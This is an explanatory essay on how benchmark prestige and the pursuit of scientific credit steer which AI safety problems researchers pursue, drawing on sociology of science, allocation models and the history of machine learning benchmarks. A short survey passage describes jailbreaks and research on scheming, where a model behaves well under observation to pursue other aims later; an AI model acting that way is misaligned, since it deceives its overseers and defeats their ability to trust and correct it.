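# How benchmark prestige steers which safety problems researchers choose to work on

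## Benchmarks, publication and the areas of AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. The field has more open problems than researchers, so it matters which problems they choose to work on. This problem choice depends partly on how important a problem seems and partly on what a researcher can expect to gain from solving it, such as a published paper, a job, a grant, or the regard of colleagues. Sociologists and economists of science call these rewards "credit".

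A benchmark is a fixed task, with data and a scoring rule, that many researchers use to compare methods or models. Researchers gain professional standing, or benchmark prestige, by creating a well-known benchmark or reaching the top of one, and to a lesser degree by having their work measured on one. If this prestige is large enough, it may draw researchers towards safety problems that have benchmarks and away from others that matter just as much.

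### What a benchmark consists of

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) divide a benchmark into four parts: a prediction target, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the results. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The target is the digit in each image, from 0 to 9. Researchers fit a model to the training images and then test it on the evaluation images, which were not used in training. The metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images that the model labels correctly, and the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

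Written out, the score is an average of errors over the n images of the evaluation set:

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the correct digit, f(xᵢ) the model's answer, and ℓ equals 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, which is about 13 mistakes on 10,000 evaluation images.

The state of the art on a benchmark is the best score so far. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the custom of justifying a new method largely by showing that it beats the state of the art on a relevant benchmark. Researchers once used MNIST to test new techniques, but it no longer serves that purpose because scores have almost no room to improve and researchers consider it solved.

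A score of this kind supports a fairly narrow conclusion. If the evaluation images are numerous, independent of the model and drawn at random from one source, the error on them is a good estimate of the error on further images from that source. Judging whether the same model could read house numbers in a photograph requires assumptions beyond the score. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, is a modest concern for digit recognition but a serious one when the property is honesty or safety.

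Benchmarks for language models often differ from the MNIST pattern. Many combine several tasks into one score, and many provide only evaluation questions, since developers train their models on text from elsewhere. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes static leaderboards, which rank models on a fixed test, from arenas, which rank them by people's votes between competing answers. Where nobody maintains a leaderboard, the comparison tables in successive papers serve much the same purpose.

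Making benchmarks has become a large line of work. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that benchmark papers made up 10.07% of its sample of research papers in 2022 and 18.16% in 2025, though the 2025 figure covers only part of the year.

### How machine learning publishes

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while researchers in other sciences use journals. The three most important general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year and has a fixed deadline for papers.

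NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are all very large. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355 (ICLR, 2026). That is 27.4% of the total, or 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision, since authors withdrew about a quarter of all submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 involved more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. ICLR's next round had 40,458 rated submissions by early November 2026.

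The review process is similar everywhere. Under the NeurIPS handbook for 2026, authors submit a paper of at most nine pages without their names on it. Anonymous reviewers rate it and comment. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) makes an initial decision with a more senior colleague. Authors may also post the paper online as a preprint under their own names, and NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers not to look for it. A safety paper can therefore circulate and collect citations before a conference accepts it, or even if none ever does.

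Acceptance still matters a great deal for careers. In explaining their submission rules for 2027, the programme chairs of ICLR say that one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power. A paper's influence may take years to show, and hiring committees cannot wait that long. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe heavy pressure on doctoral students to publish at the top venues. They also calculate that AI publications per faculty member more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 a year, counting a professor who works in n areas as 1/n of a person in each. This calculation is firmer than their evidence about the community's mood, which comes from 405 discussion threads on a single Reddit forum.

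Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to five years of first-round ratings. In their model, the correlation between two independent reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in the 2027 round, where 1 would mean identical reviews and 0 unrelated ones. They then simulated the 2027 conference twice with different reviewers, accepting the top 32% of papers each time. Only 47% of the papers accepted the first time were accepted again, compared with 32% expected by chance. A paper in the top tenth by quality still had a one in four chance of rejection. These figures are simulated, and they define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers' ratings have in common, but they suggest that for a wide range of middling-to-good papers, acceptance depends heavily on who reviews them.

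According to the ICLR chairs, reviewers judge a paper's correctness, which is mostly objective but can take enormous effort to verify, and its significance, which is "entirely subjective". A new best score on a familiar benchmark should help them judge both, because they can compare the score with earlier ones and the benchmark's reputation is some assurance that the problem is worth solving. An author whose paper is borderline would then have a reason to choose a problem with a familiar benchmark. This reasoning is plausible but remains an inference, because Arbuzov and colleagues did not examine whether benchmark results raise a paper's ratings.

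A little direct testimony comes from Sadeghi and colleagues, who interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards. The three in natural language processing described pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while the two in human–computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported none. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about language-model leaderboards beforehand. The sample was small and recruited through one university department and personal acquaintances, so it cannot show how common the pressure is. The split between the interviewees suggests that the pressure depends more on a subfield's customs than on individual temperament.

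The formal rules at NeurIPS do not require a benchmark result. Authors can label a paper as theory, as an early test of a risky idea, or as a negative result, and reviewers get separate guidance for each label. However, NeurIPS says it expects the bar for risky ideas and negative results to be high.

### The main areas of AI safety research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the field into four broad problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and "external safety", which means using machine learning to counter dangers in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. A finer division is more useful here because the smaller areas differ in whether a program can score success without a person judging every result.

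Adversarial robustness is the area closest to the MNIST pattern. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. In the standard version of the problem, an attacker adds a change δ to an image x, and the size of the change may not exceed a small limit, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The letter p indicates how size is measured; with p = ∞, for instance, no pixel may change by more than ε. A program can compute the score, which is the share of images the model still classifies correctly, but the result covers only the attacks the tester tried. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2021 that research largely concentrated on this version, and advised against focusing too heavily on any one simplification. A criminal disguising malicious software, for example, only has to get it past the detector and doesn't need to make it nearly identical to a harmless program.

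Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. With language models, much of the work is finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Scoring is largely automatic here too. The tester sends a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many the model fulfils. A second model usually judges the responses, and its mistakes affect the score. A fixed list will miss kinds of failure that its writers did not foresee.

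Developers use alignment training to try to make models act as people intend. For example, they ask people to compare pairs of answers and reward the model for giving the kind people prefer. Programs can score some of the resulting behaviour, such as how often a model follows an instruction, but they cannot directly score whether good behaviour will persist in situations unlike those in training.

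Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people can no longer fully check. Such work almost by definition has no answer key, so researchers build test settings in which they know the right answers and the supervisor does not. For example, a weak model might supervise a stronger one on questions with known solutions. A program can score the results, but people have to judge how well the test resembles the real problem.

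Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. They have no list of correct explanations to check their findings against, so much of the evidence is demonstration and argument. They can get partial scores by planting a known behaviour in a model and recording how often a method uncovers it, or by predicting what will happen when they switch off an internal component and then checking.

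Research on deception and scheming concerns models that mislead the people who use or oversee them. Scheming is the narrower worry that a model might behave well under observation to pursue other aims later. Staged scenarios let researchers count deceptive acts automatically, but a low count is hard to interpret because the model may be honest or may have recognised the test.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they should reason, including agents that are part of the world they reason about. Its results are definitions and theorems. A computer can check a proof but not whether the definitions the proof starts from capture the right idea, and there is no dataset for comparing rival definitions.

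These areas overlap (a jailbreak is a kind of adversarial example), but their scoring differs enough to matter for what follows.

### The claim and its two rivals

The claim under examination is that when only one of two equally important safety problems has a respected benchmark, more researchers will work on that problem because of the benchmark. If the claim is true, some of those researchers would have chosen a different problem had the benchmark never existed and everything else stayed the same.

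Two weaker claims can be mistaken for the claim that benchmark prestige steers researchers' choice of problems. One is that benchmarks follow attention, because people build them for problems that many researchers already work on. A popular problem would then acquire benchmarks without owing its popularity to them. The other is that benchmarks and attention both follow tractability, the ease of making progress on a problem. A question that researchers can state precisely is easier to turn into a benchmark and easier to work on, and it would attract people with or without a leaderboard.

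Under all three claims, we would expect more researchers to work on problems that have benchmarks, so counting researchers cannot distinguish between the claims. Timing helps somewhat. If benchmarks follow attention, the number of researchers should start growing before the benchmark appears; if benchmarks attract researchers, much of the growth should come afterwards. Tractability is harder to rule out, since a single advance can make a problem both workable and measurable. The small-perturbation version of adversarial robustness, for example, gave researchers a clear question and a score at the same time.

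The most informative cases for judging whether benchmarks steer researchers are those where the benchmark changes but the problem does not. A funder might pay for a benchmark on a neglected question, or a respected benchmark might lose its reputation while the problem behind it stays open. MNIST is a poor test because researchers moved on as scores approached 100%, when there was little left to do on the task itself.

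Even where a benchmark does attract people, prestige need not be the cause, because a ready-made dataset with earlier results to compare against saves a great deal of work. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) illustrates the difficulty of separating these explanations. The study examined what distinguished popular datasets from others, using language and vision datasets with first recorded results in 2018 and measuring popularity by the number of papers that reported results on them. Its rationale for a hypothesis about dedicated leaderboards includes both explanations, since a leaderboard gives people an incentive to use a dataset and is also a sign that the dataset is more carefully prepared and user-friendly. The popular datasets did differ from the rest in the number of different tasks they served (2 against 1, p = 0.007), but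 that number includes tasks their creators never planned, so popularity may have produced the variety. Isolating the effect of prestige would require evidence that researchers prefer a famous benchmark to an obscure one that is just as easy to use.

A benchmark's effect on the choice of problems is hard to measure. Because there is no agreed scale of importance, in practice one has to compare a problem before and after its benchmark appeared, or compare closely related problems. Papers are far easier to count than researchers, but if a benchmark makes papers quicker to finish, the same fifty people may publish twice as much, and the increase will look like an influx of researchers that never happened. It also matters where any newcomers came from, because a benchmark that draws people from ordinary image recognition adds to the effort on safety, whereas one that draws them from scalable oversight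 only moves effort between safety problems.

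## How the pursuit of credit shapes the choice of problem

Benchmark prestige can change which problems researchers work on only if credit influences their choices. Sociologists, philosophers and economists have studied that influence in other sciences for decades, using interviews, publication records and formal models. None of the work described here tested AI safety researchers, so it can make an effect of benchmarks plausible but cannot establish one.

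### Recognition as the main reward

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that the main reward in science is recognition from fellow scientists, and that material rewards largely serve to reinforce it. Much of his evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for a given piece of work and unknown scientists too little. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. The laureates are more believable than people with a grievance because they had gained from the effect, but interviews cannot measure its size.

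Merton connected the effect to a shortage of attention. Surveys from the period found that any one chemist read only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals, and that about half the reports in psychology's core journals would each be read by 1% of psychologists or fewer. Scientists therefore look for cues about what deserves their time, such as the author's name, which accounted for between 15% and 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. A good score on a famous benchmark might partly make up for an unknown name, since readers should be able to judge it as easily as reviewers can. If so, newcomers have more to gain than established researchers from choosing a problem with a benchmark. Merton did not consider benchmarks, and this extension of his argument is untested.

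In *La spécificité du champ scientifique* (1975), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described science as a "field", a system of positions whose holders compete for scientific authority. He saw this authority as a kind of capital that combines technical ability with social power, and thought it futile to separate the scientific causes of what researchers do from the social ones. The only people who can confer authority on a scientist's results tend to be rivals for the same authority. On this account, choosing a problem is both an intellectual judgement and a bid for standing, and a researcher who picks a fashionable problem is not necessarily being cynical.

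Koch and Peterson (2024) observe in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that Merton and Bourdieu both believed scientists work primarily for an audience of other scientists. AI safety fits this description less well because companies, governments and journalists also follow the results. Most of them can compare two scores more easily than they can assess a theoretical argument. Formal evaluation by a score may therefore give outsiders more influence over who earns credit than organic evaluation by peers would.

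### Safe topics and risky ones

The best measurements of how credit varies with the choice of topic come from biomedical chemistry. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network from 6,455,756 abstracts in MEDLINE, the index of the US National Library of Medicine. They linked two chemicals whenever an article dealt with both. They then sorted the links published between 1983 and 2008 by whether they repeated a known relationship, joined two known chemicals for the first time, or involved a chemical new to the literature.

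Repeated relationships made up 85.8% of the total, new relationships between known chemicals 12.4%, and links to new chemicals 1.8%. These shares barely changed over 25 years, even though the ratio of unexplored to known pairs of chemicals rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. The researchers concluded that scientists were leaving many opportunities unused, although most of the unexplored pairs were surely not worth studying.

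Novel work earned more citations when it reached publication. Papers that only repeated known relationships received 8.38 citations on average, papers with at least one new relationship 11.00, and papers with at least one new chemical 12.90. Citations to the rarer kinds of work also varied more, so a novel paper was a less predictable investment. To compare the strategies properly, however, one also has to count the projects that produced no paper at all. The expected reward for a project is

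expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published

A scientist who cares only about expected citations would do equally well studying a new relationship or a repeated one if the new work were 76% (8.38/11.00) as likely to be published as the repeated work. For a new chemical, the break-even figure is 65%. If conventional projects succeeded 80% of the time, projects on new relationships would have to succeed about 61% of the time to match them, and projects on new chemicals 52%.

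Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects did well enough to match conventional ones, and inferred that conventional topics bring more citations on average. This is the weakest step in their argument, because their data did not include failed projects. That gap also makes it unclear whether novel links are rare in print because few scientists look for them or because many look and find nothing. The finding that novel papers receive more citations, with more variation, does not depend on any assumption about failures.

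Scientists who want more than a steady record may have another reason to take risks. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry published novel links more often than typical scientists did. Merton's laureates had similar tastes. One recalled that early in his career he was given a problem that could not fail because the method was well established, and he left it for one where nothing was known. But Zuckerman interviewed people who had taken risks and succeeded. Scientists who made the same choice and found nothing would not have been on her list, so the laureates' success is poor evidence that taking risks is a good career strategy.

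Improving the best score on an established benchmark resembles the conventional strategy in some respects, because the problem is familiar, the contribution is usually incremental, and earlier papers provide a template. James Evans, one of the three researchers, has argued that when young scientists are under pressure to publish often, they will favour incremental experiments, which journals are more likely to accept. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), he suggested rewarding whole groups or funding investigators independently of any one project, so they could spread their risks. If machine learning works the same way, benchmarks should appeal most to researchers who need to publish soon.

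### How competition for credit divides researchers

The reward for working on a problem depends on who else is working on it, so individual incentives alone do not determine how many researchers work on each problem. Merton raised a version of this question when he asked how much duplicated effort is worthwhile before further attempts add almost nothing to the chance of a solution.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher analyzed the question mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists who could use either of two methods to find the structure of an important molecule, one more promising than the other. If every chemist picks the more promising method, the community fails if only the other would have worked. A planner would usually assign some chemists to each method.

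Suppose there are N chemists, and the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is p(1 − exp(−kn)). Here p is the highest chance the method could ever reach, and k governs how quickly effort pays off. Each additional person helps, but by less than the one before. If the two methods have ceilings p₁ and p₂ and cannot both succeed, the planner should put this many people on the first:

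n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Kitcher then replaced the planner with ambitious chemists who each want the prize for finding the structure. If a method works, everyone using it has the same chance of winning, so a chemist's chance of winning with the first method is that method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. A chemist will switch to the second method if their chance of winning would be higher there, counting themselves among its users. As more chemists use the better method, the worse one comes to offer an individual chemist a better chance of winning, and some switch.

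When adding chemists quickly raises each method's chance of success toward its ceiling, the number using the first method settles near n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂). With ceilings of 0.5 and 0.4 and a hundred chemists, about 56 would use the first method and 44 the second. If the ceilings are close, the community's chance of success is then almost as high as the planner could make it. Chemists who want only fame can therefore divide the work better than chemists who each follow the most promising method.

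In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens examines the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. By the philosopher Felipe Romero's summary, Strevens argues that the rule distributes researchers in a way that roughly maximises the benefit to society. Romero objects that it also discourages replication, since repeating someone else's finding earns little credit.

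Kitcher's chemists choose between methods for solving one problem. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, modelled a scientist deciding whether to leave everyday research and join a race to solve a major problem. The winner gets a prize V, and everyone who enters pays a fixed cost F for equipment or for learning new techniques. A scientist's chance of winning is h/H, where h is that person's "scientific capital" (ability and resources) and H is the total capital of everyone in the race. With difficulty d and the value x of the ordinary research given up, the expected payoff is

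U = (h/H)(V − xd) − F

In their example, the prize is 20, the entry cost 4, the difficulty 5 and the value of other research 1. Alice has capital of 10, Bob 5 and Carol, who is early in her career, 4. If Alice and Bob are already competing, Carol's payoff from joining them is (4/19) × 15 − 4, or −0.84, so she stays out. She would join if the prize rose to 25 or the entry cost fell to 3.

A benchmark's prestige could plausibly increase the credit researchers can earn from a problem, while its ready-made dataset makes the problem easier to start on. Carol's arrival alone would not show which of the two had attracted her.

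Bergstrom and colleagues also examined what happens when scientists can publish partial results. In one example, two microbiologists with capital of 10 and 6 face a two-stage problem whose first stage carries the larger reward. When the entry cost of the second stage rises from 5 to 6, the weaker competitor's expected payoff there falls from 0.625 to −0.375. That scientist still joins the first stage and publishes if successful, but leaves the second stage to the other, which raises the expected time to finish it by 60%. Benchmarks offer many such partial results because each improvement in the score can become a paper. The same incentive might lead researchers to collect the early gains on a safety problem and leave once further progress takes more effort or earns less credit.

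### A worked illustration with two problems

A small calculation shows how differences in recognition could matter. Its numbers are invented, and it is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate for any real field. One hundred identical researchers divide between problem A, whose solution is worth 1, and problem B, whose solution is worth 2. If n people work on either problem, the chance that they solve it is

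P(n) = 1 − exp(−0.02n)

One person has about a 2% chance of solving a problem, fifty people have 63%, and all one hundred have 86%. If *a* people work on problem A and *b* people work on problem B, which is worth twice as much, the total expected value is P(*a*) + 2P(*b*), where P(*n*) is the chance that *n* people solve the problem they work on.

The total is highest when moving one more person in either direction would gain nothing. This is the condition of equal marginal value:

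0.02 × exp(−0.02a) = 2 × 0.02 × exp(−0.02b)

Taking logarithms gives b − a = ln 2 / 0.02, or about 34.7. Since a + b = 100, the best division is about 33 people on A and 67 on B. The marginal value there is 0.0104 for both A and B, and the total expected value is 1.96. Kitcher's formula gives the same division if the values 1 and 2 replace his two ceilings.

Now suppose that the researchers want credit, and that those working on a problem share equally whatever credit its solution earns. Problem A has a benchmark, so the field recognises a solution to it with probability 0.9. Problem B has none, and the field recognises a solution with probability 0.2. Researchers will keep moving until expected credit per head is equal, or as nearly equal as whole people allow:

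0.9 × P(a)/a = 0.2 × 2 × P(b)/b

The hundred people settle at about 98 on A and 2 on B. Each person on A then expects 0.9 × 0.859/98 = 0.00789 units of credit, and each person on B expects 0.4 × 0.0392/2 = 0.00784. Moving from A to B would reduce a person's expected credit to 0.00776, and moving from B to A would also reduce it very slightly. The total expected value drops to 0.94, less than half of what the group could achieve.

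If the recognition of B rises to 0.4, the balance shifts to about 57 researchers on A and 43 on B. Credit per researcher is 0.9 × 0.680/57 = 0.01074 on A and 0.8 × 0.577/43 = 0.01073 on B. The total expected value recovers to 1.83, or 94% of the maximum.

| Recognition of A | Recognition of B | People on A | People on B | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 57 | 43 | 1.83 |
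| 0.9 | 0.6 | 33 | 67 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 91 | 1.84 |

The shift is so large because crowding is a weak deterrent here. The chance of success per person, P(n)/n, is 0.0198 for someone working alone and 0.0086 for each of a hundred people, so crowding can reduce it by a factor of at most 2.29. With recognition of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, a solution to A brings 2.25 times as much expected credit as a solution to B, which is almost enough to outweigh that reduction. If the recognition of B fell just below 0.2, nobody would work on it.

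The loss would be smaller for easier problems. If one person working alone had about a 10% chance of success (replacing 0.02 with 0.1), recognition of 0.9 and 0.2 would divide researchers about 70 to 30, and the total expected value would be 97% of the maximum. Uneven recognition does the most harm when a problem is hard enough that additional people still make a real difference, which seems true of much of AI safety.

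Equal recognition also draws too many people to B. When the field recognises both solutions with probability 0.9, each person responds to an average share of the credit and ignores how little one more person adds. In this example, the ideal probability of recognition for B is about 0.6. Kleinberg and Oren reached a general version of this result in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*. If successful researchers share credit in proportion to a project's importance, their choices will usually be worse than the best possible arrangement, and credit out of proportion to importance can improve them. A benchmark that brings some extra credit to a less important problem may therefore be harmless or even helpful.

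One could also object that the calculation gives full value to solutions that nobody recognises. Merton held that work advances science only when other scientists notice and use it. If an unrecognised solution is worth nothing, A and B are effectively worth 0.9 and 0.4, and the best division is about 70 people on A and 30 on B. Too many credit-seekers still work on A, but the excess is much smaller. It might then be more useful to make solutions to B easier to recognise than to persuade people to work on it for less credit.

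### When the race for credit works well

The pursuit of credit can keep researchers from all working on the same promising idea, and it rewards them for entering neglected areas. Bourdieu argued in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991) that scientists can satisfy their own interests only by using all the available scientific resources to overcome obstacles that their competitors also face. If a benchmark measures the right thing, competition for the top place may be an effective way to organise research.

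Benchmarks mainly weaken the assumption that credit follows value in the same way on every problem. Kitcher assumed that any answer his chemists produced would be "recognizably either correct or incorrect", and the prize was the same whichever method found the molecule's structure. A chemist could therefore move to the neglected method confident that a success would be noticed, but a researcher who leaves a benchmarked problem for an unmeasured one often can't count on that. Bergstrom and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that scientists gain prestige from problems of little value to society while very important problems go undervalued.

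There are other reasons to doubt that ambition will always spread people efficiently. Michael Weisberg reports on his research page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two assumptions of the Kitcher and Strevens models, the models behaved in qualitatively different ways. Kitcher had defended one idealisation, that scientists know each method's chance of success, as a tidier version of the rough judgements they make anyway. The example with problems A and B supports only limited conclusions for a similar reason, since its exact division into 98 and 2 depends on researchers knowing all the probabilities and caring only about credit.

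Kitcher found a further difficulty when a line of work needs a critical mass. He considered methods whose chance of success grows slowly at first, rises quickly once enough people have joined, and then levels off. Suppose that two equally promising methods each need 40 people to reach their full potential, and all hundred researchers are using the first. Under Kitcher's formula, a researcher who switches alone has about 0.2% of the second method's full chance of success, while one who stays has a 1% share of the first method's. Nobody will switch alone, although dividing the group would be better for everyone. A laboratory of six would do slightly better by switching together than by staying, so Kitcher saw some value in laboratory heads who can take their students with them. A safety problem might stay neglected for the same reason, even if solving it would earn full recognition.

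Competition can also lower the quality of research. *Race to the Bottom*, by Hill and Stein, models scientists who must choose how long to let a project mature when someone else might publish first. In the model, the projects with the greatest scientific potential draw the most competitors, so scientists rush them the most. Extra researchers on an important problem may therefore add less than their number suggests.

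### Changing the work to suit the ranking

In all these models, competition affects how many people work on a problem or how long they spend on it, but the problem itself stays the same. A public ranking can also change what the work aims at. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied this effect in American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. They used "reactivity" to mean that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. For example, law schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores, and some placed weaker applicants in part-time programmes, where the ranking did not count their scores.

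Espeland and Sauder distinguished two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In the first, applicants and employers treated small differences in rank as real differences in quality, and their decisions helped make those differences real. Commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into a single number, drew attention to what the number included and away from everything else a school might do well.

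Similarly, a safety research group might still describe its subject as honesty or robustness while narrowing its daily work to whatever raises a particular score. Counting the researchers on each problem would miss this change, because nobody would have switched problems. The comparison is limited because a law school could not withdraw from the magazine's ranking, whereas a researcher can often choose a different benchmark or work without one, though they would lose some recognition.

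## How benchmarks narrowed machine learning research

Machine learning is the best-documented case of benchmarks changing what a whole field works on. Koch and Peterson traced its history from 1956 to 2021 using 45 long interviews, archives and about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences. Their interviewees included government officials who had introduced benchmarks and researchers at companies and universities. They used the interviews and archives to study motives, and the papers, which date from 1993 to 2018, to measure how research on rival methods grew or stalled.

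They organise this history around the difference between organic and formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a result, and over the following years other researchers decide what it is worth by using or ignoring it, weighing many qualities such as novelty, cost and robustness. In formal evaluation, someone chooses one or a few measures in advance, so results can be judged quickly. Most sciences use both. Microbiologists may argue for years about how a bacterium behaves, but once a treatment depends on the answer, people want a clear test.

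### From rival schools to measured tasks

For its first three decades, AI research had no effective evaluation. Most of its leaders favoured symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate concepts according to explicit rules, but they disagreed about what intelligence was and what would count as a good theory of it. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and success on these rarely extended to harder tasks. The main funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which gave a few university groups large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on how confident a speaker seemed in front of the other grant holders. In the late 1980s, after companies had oversold programs built from hand-written rules, funders and investors withdrew, in what researchers call an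 "AI winter".

By the mid-1980s, speech recognition had long since lost its funders' trust. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears of DARPA proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate team would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the company BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach was better. The statistical model won narrowly, and a year later, with five more teams competing, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

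The teams in these early contests competed for money when it was scarce. Prestige became a larger part of the reward later, when conferences began to hold their own contests and researchers kept public leaderboards. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art result eventually became necessary, though never sufficient, for acceptance at the major conferences.

Even so, the field stayed varied for about 25 years. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks each had a period of popularity. They were about equally accurate with the data and computers of the time, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds. Authors often plotted learning curves, which show how many examples a method needs to reach a given accuracy, and theorists valued methods that needed little data or computation. Benchmarks alone therefore cannot explain why the field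 narrowed after 2012.

### The shift after ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which programs sorted into 1,000 categories in an annual contest. The best error rate in the first two years was 25.8%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet reached 16.4%, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up. Its design was similar to a network from 1989. The main advance was training it on graphics cards, which let its makers use 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with about 10,000 in the older network. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) reports that by 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

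Koch and Peterson measured the wider effect by searching the papers in their dataset for keywords belonging to five approaches and estimating how fast new papers on each appeared. The rate for deep learning began rising sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of it shrank, and Koch and Peterson describe this relative decline as fading away. The same pattern could arise if hardly anyone switched and newcomers went straight into deep learning. The keywords also track methods rather than problems, so someone who replaced a support vector machine with a neural network might still have been working on the same problem.

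Dotan and Milli point out that winning a benchmark contest does not always redirect a field. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, with much less effect than AlexNet's ImageNet victory. ImageNet's prestige may not explain the difference. In its first two years the ImageNet contest was only a side event to an older one, PASCAL VOC, and some of its prestige probably came from AlexNet's victory. ImageNet was also far larger, with 1,461,406 images in 2010 against PASCAL's 19,737, so it offered better evidence that the winning method would work elsewhere.

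### How accuracy and scale reinforced each other

After 2012, benchmarks and large neural networks each made the other more important. Larger networks trained on more data usually scored better, while rival methods gained much less from graphics cards and large datasets. Researchers who needed a state-of-the-art score could get one most safely by slightly improving the current best network. Each improvement raised the score that any different approach had to beat, even if that approach was new and its competitors had years of tuning.

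The need for scale also gave technology companies more influence over the field. Google and Facebook had the data and the computers, and adding more of both brought fairly predictable gains. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that the improvement might diminish "but at least you are guaranteed", whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Companies and elite universities produced most of the widely used benchmarks. A researcher told AIhub that, in a study of some 400 institutions, about 12 had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

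Large networks were hard to judge by anything except their scores. Earlier theory had favoured simple models that used data efficiently, but enormous networks were neither simple nor data-efficient and still predicted well. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, describes the relationship between deep learning and benchmarks as a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which deep learning excelled. Because it was hard to explain why the networks worked, organic evaluation became harder and researchers relied more on benchmarks. The study calls the result a "monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop.

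Some researchers objected to the loss of theory. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy when they received an award at NeurIPS in 2017. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, replied that rejecting methods because theory could not yet explain them was like looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. Critics could make the same comparison about researchers who work only on problems they can score.

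It is hard to say how much of the narrowing benchmarks caused, because Koch and Peterson studied one field and had no comparison case with the same graphics cards, datasets and corporate money but without benchmarks. Deep learning would probably have grown substantially anyway. Still, benchmarks probably contributed, since Koch and Peterson's evidence shows how authors, reviewers and companies each had reasons to favour the method with the best score.

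### What a ranking leaves out

Dotan and Milli argue that researchers also changed their idea of a fair test. If one method is more accurate with a thousand training examples and another with a million, which one is better depends on how much data the test should allow. After 2012, researchers increasingly compared methods in settings with abundant data and computing power, where deep learning does best. Before 2012, the computing power used for landmark results doubled about every two years, and afterwards it doubled about every three and a half months.

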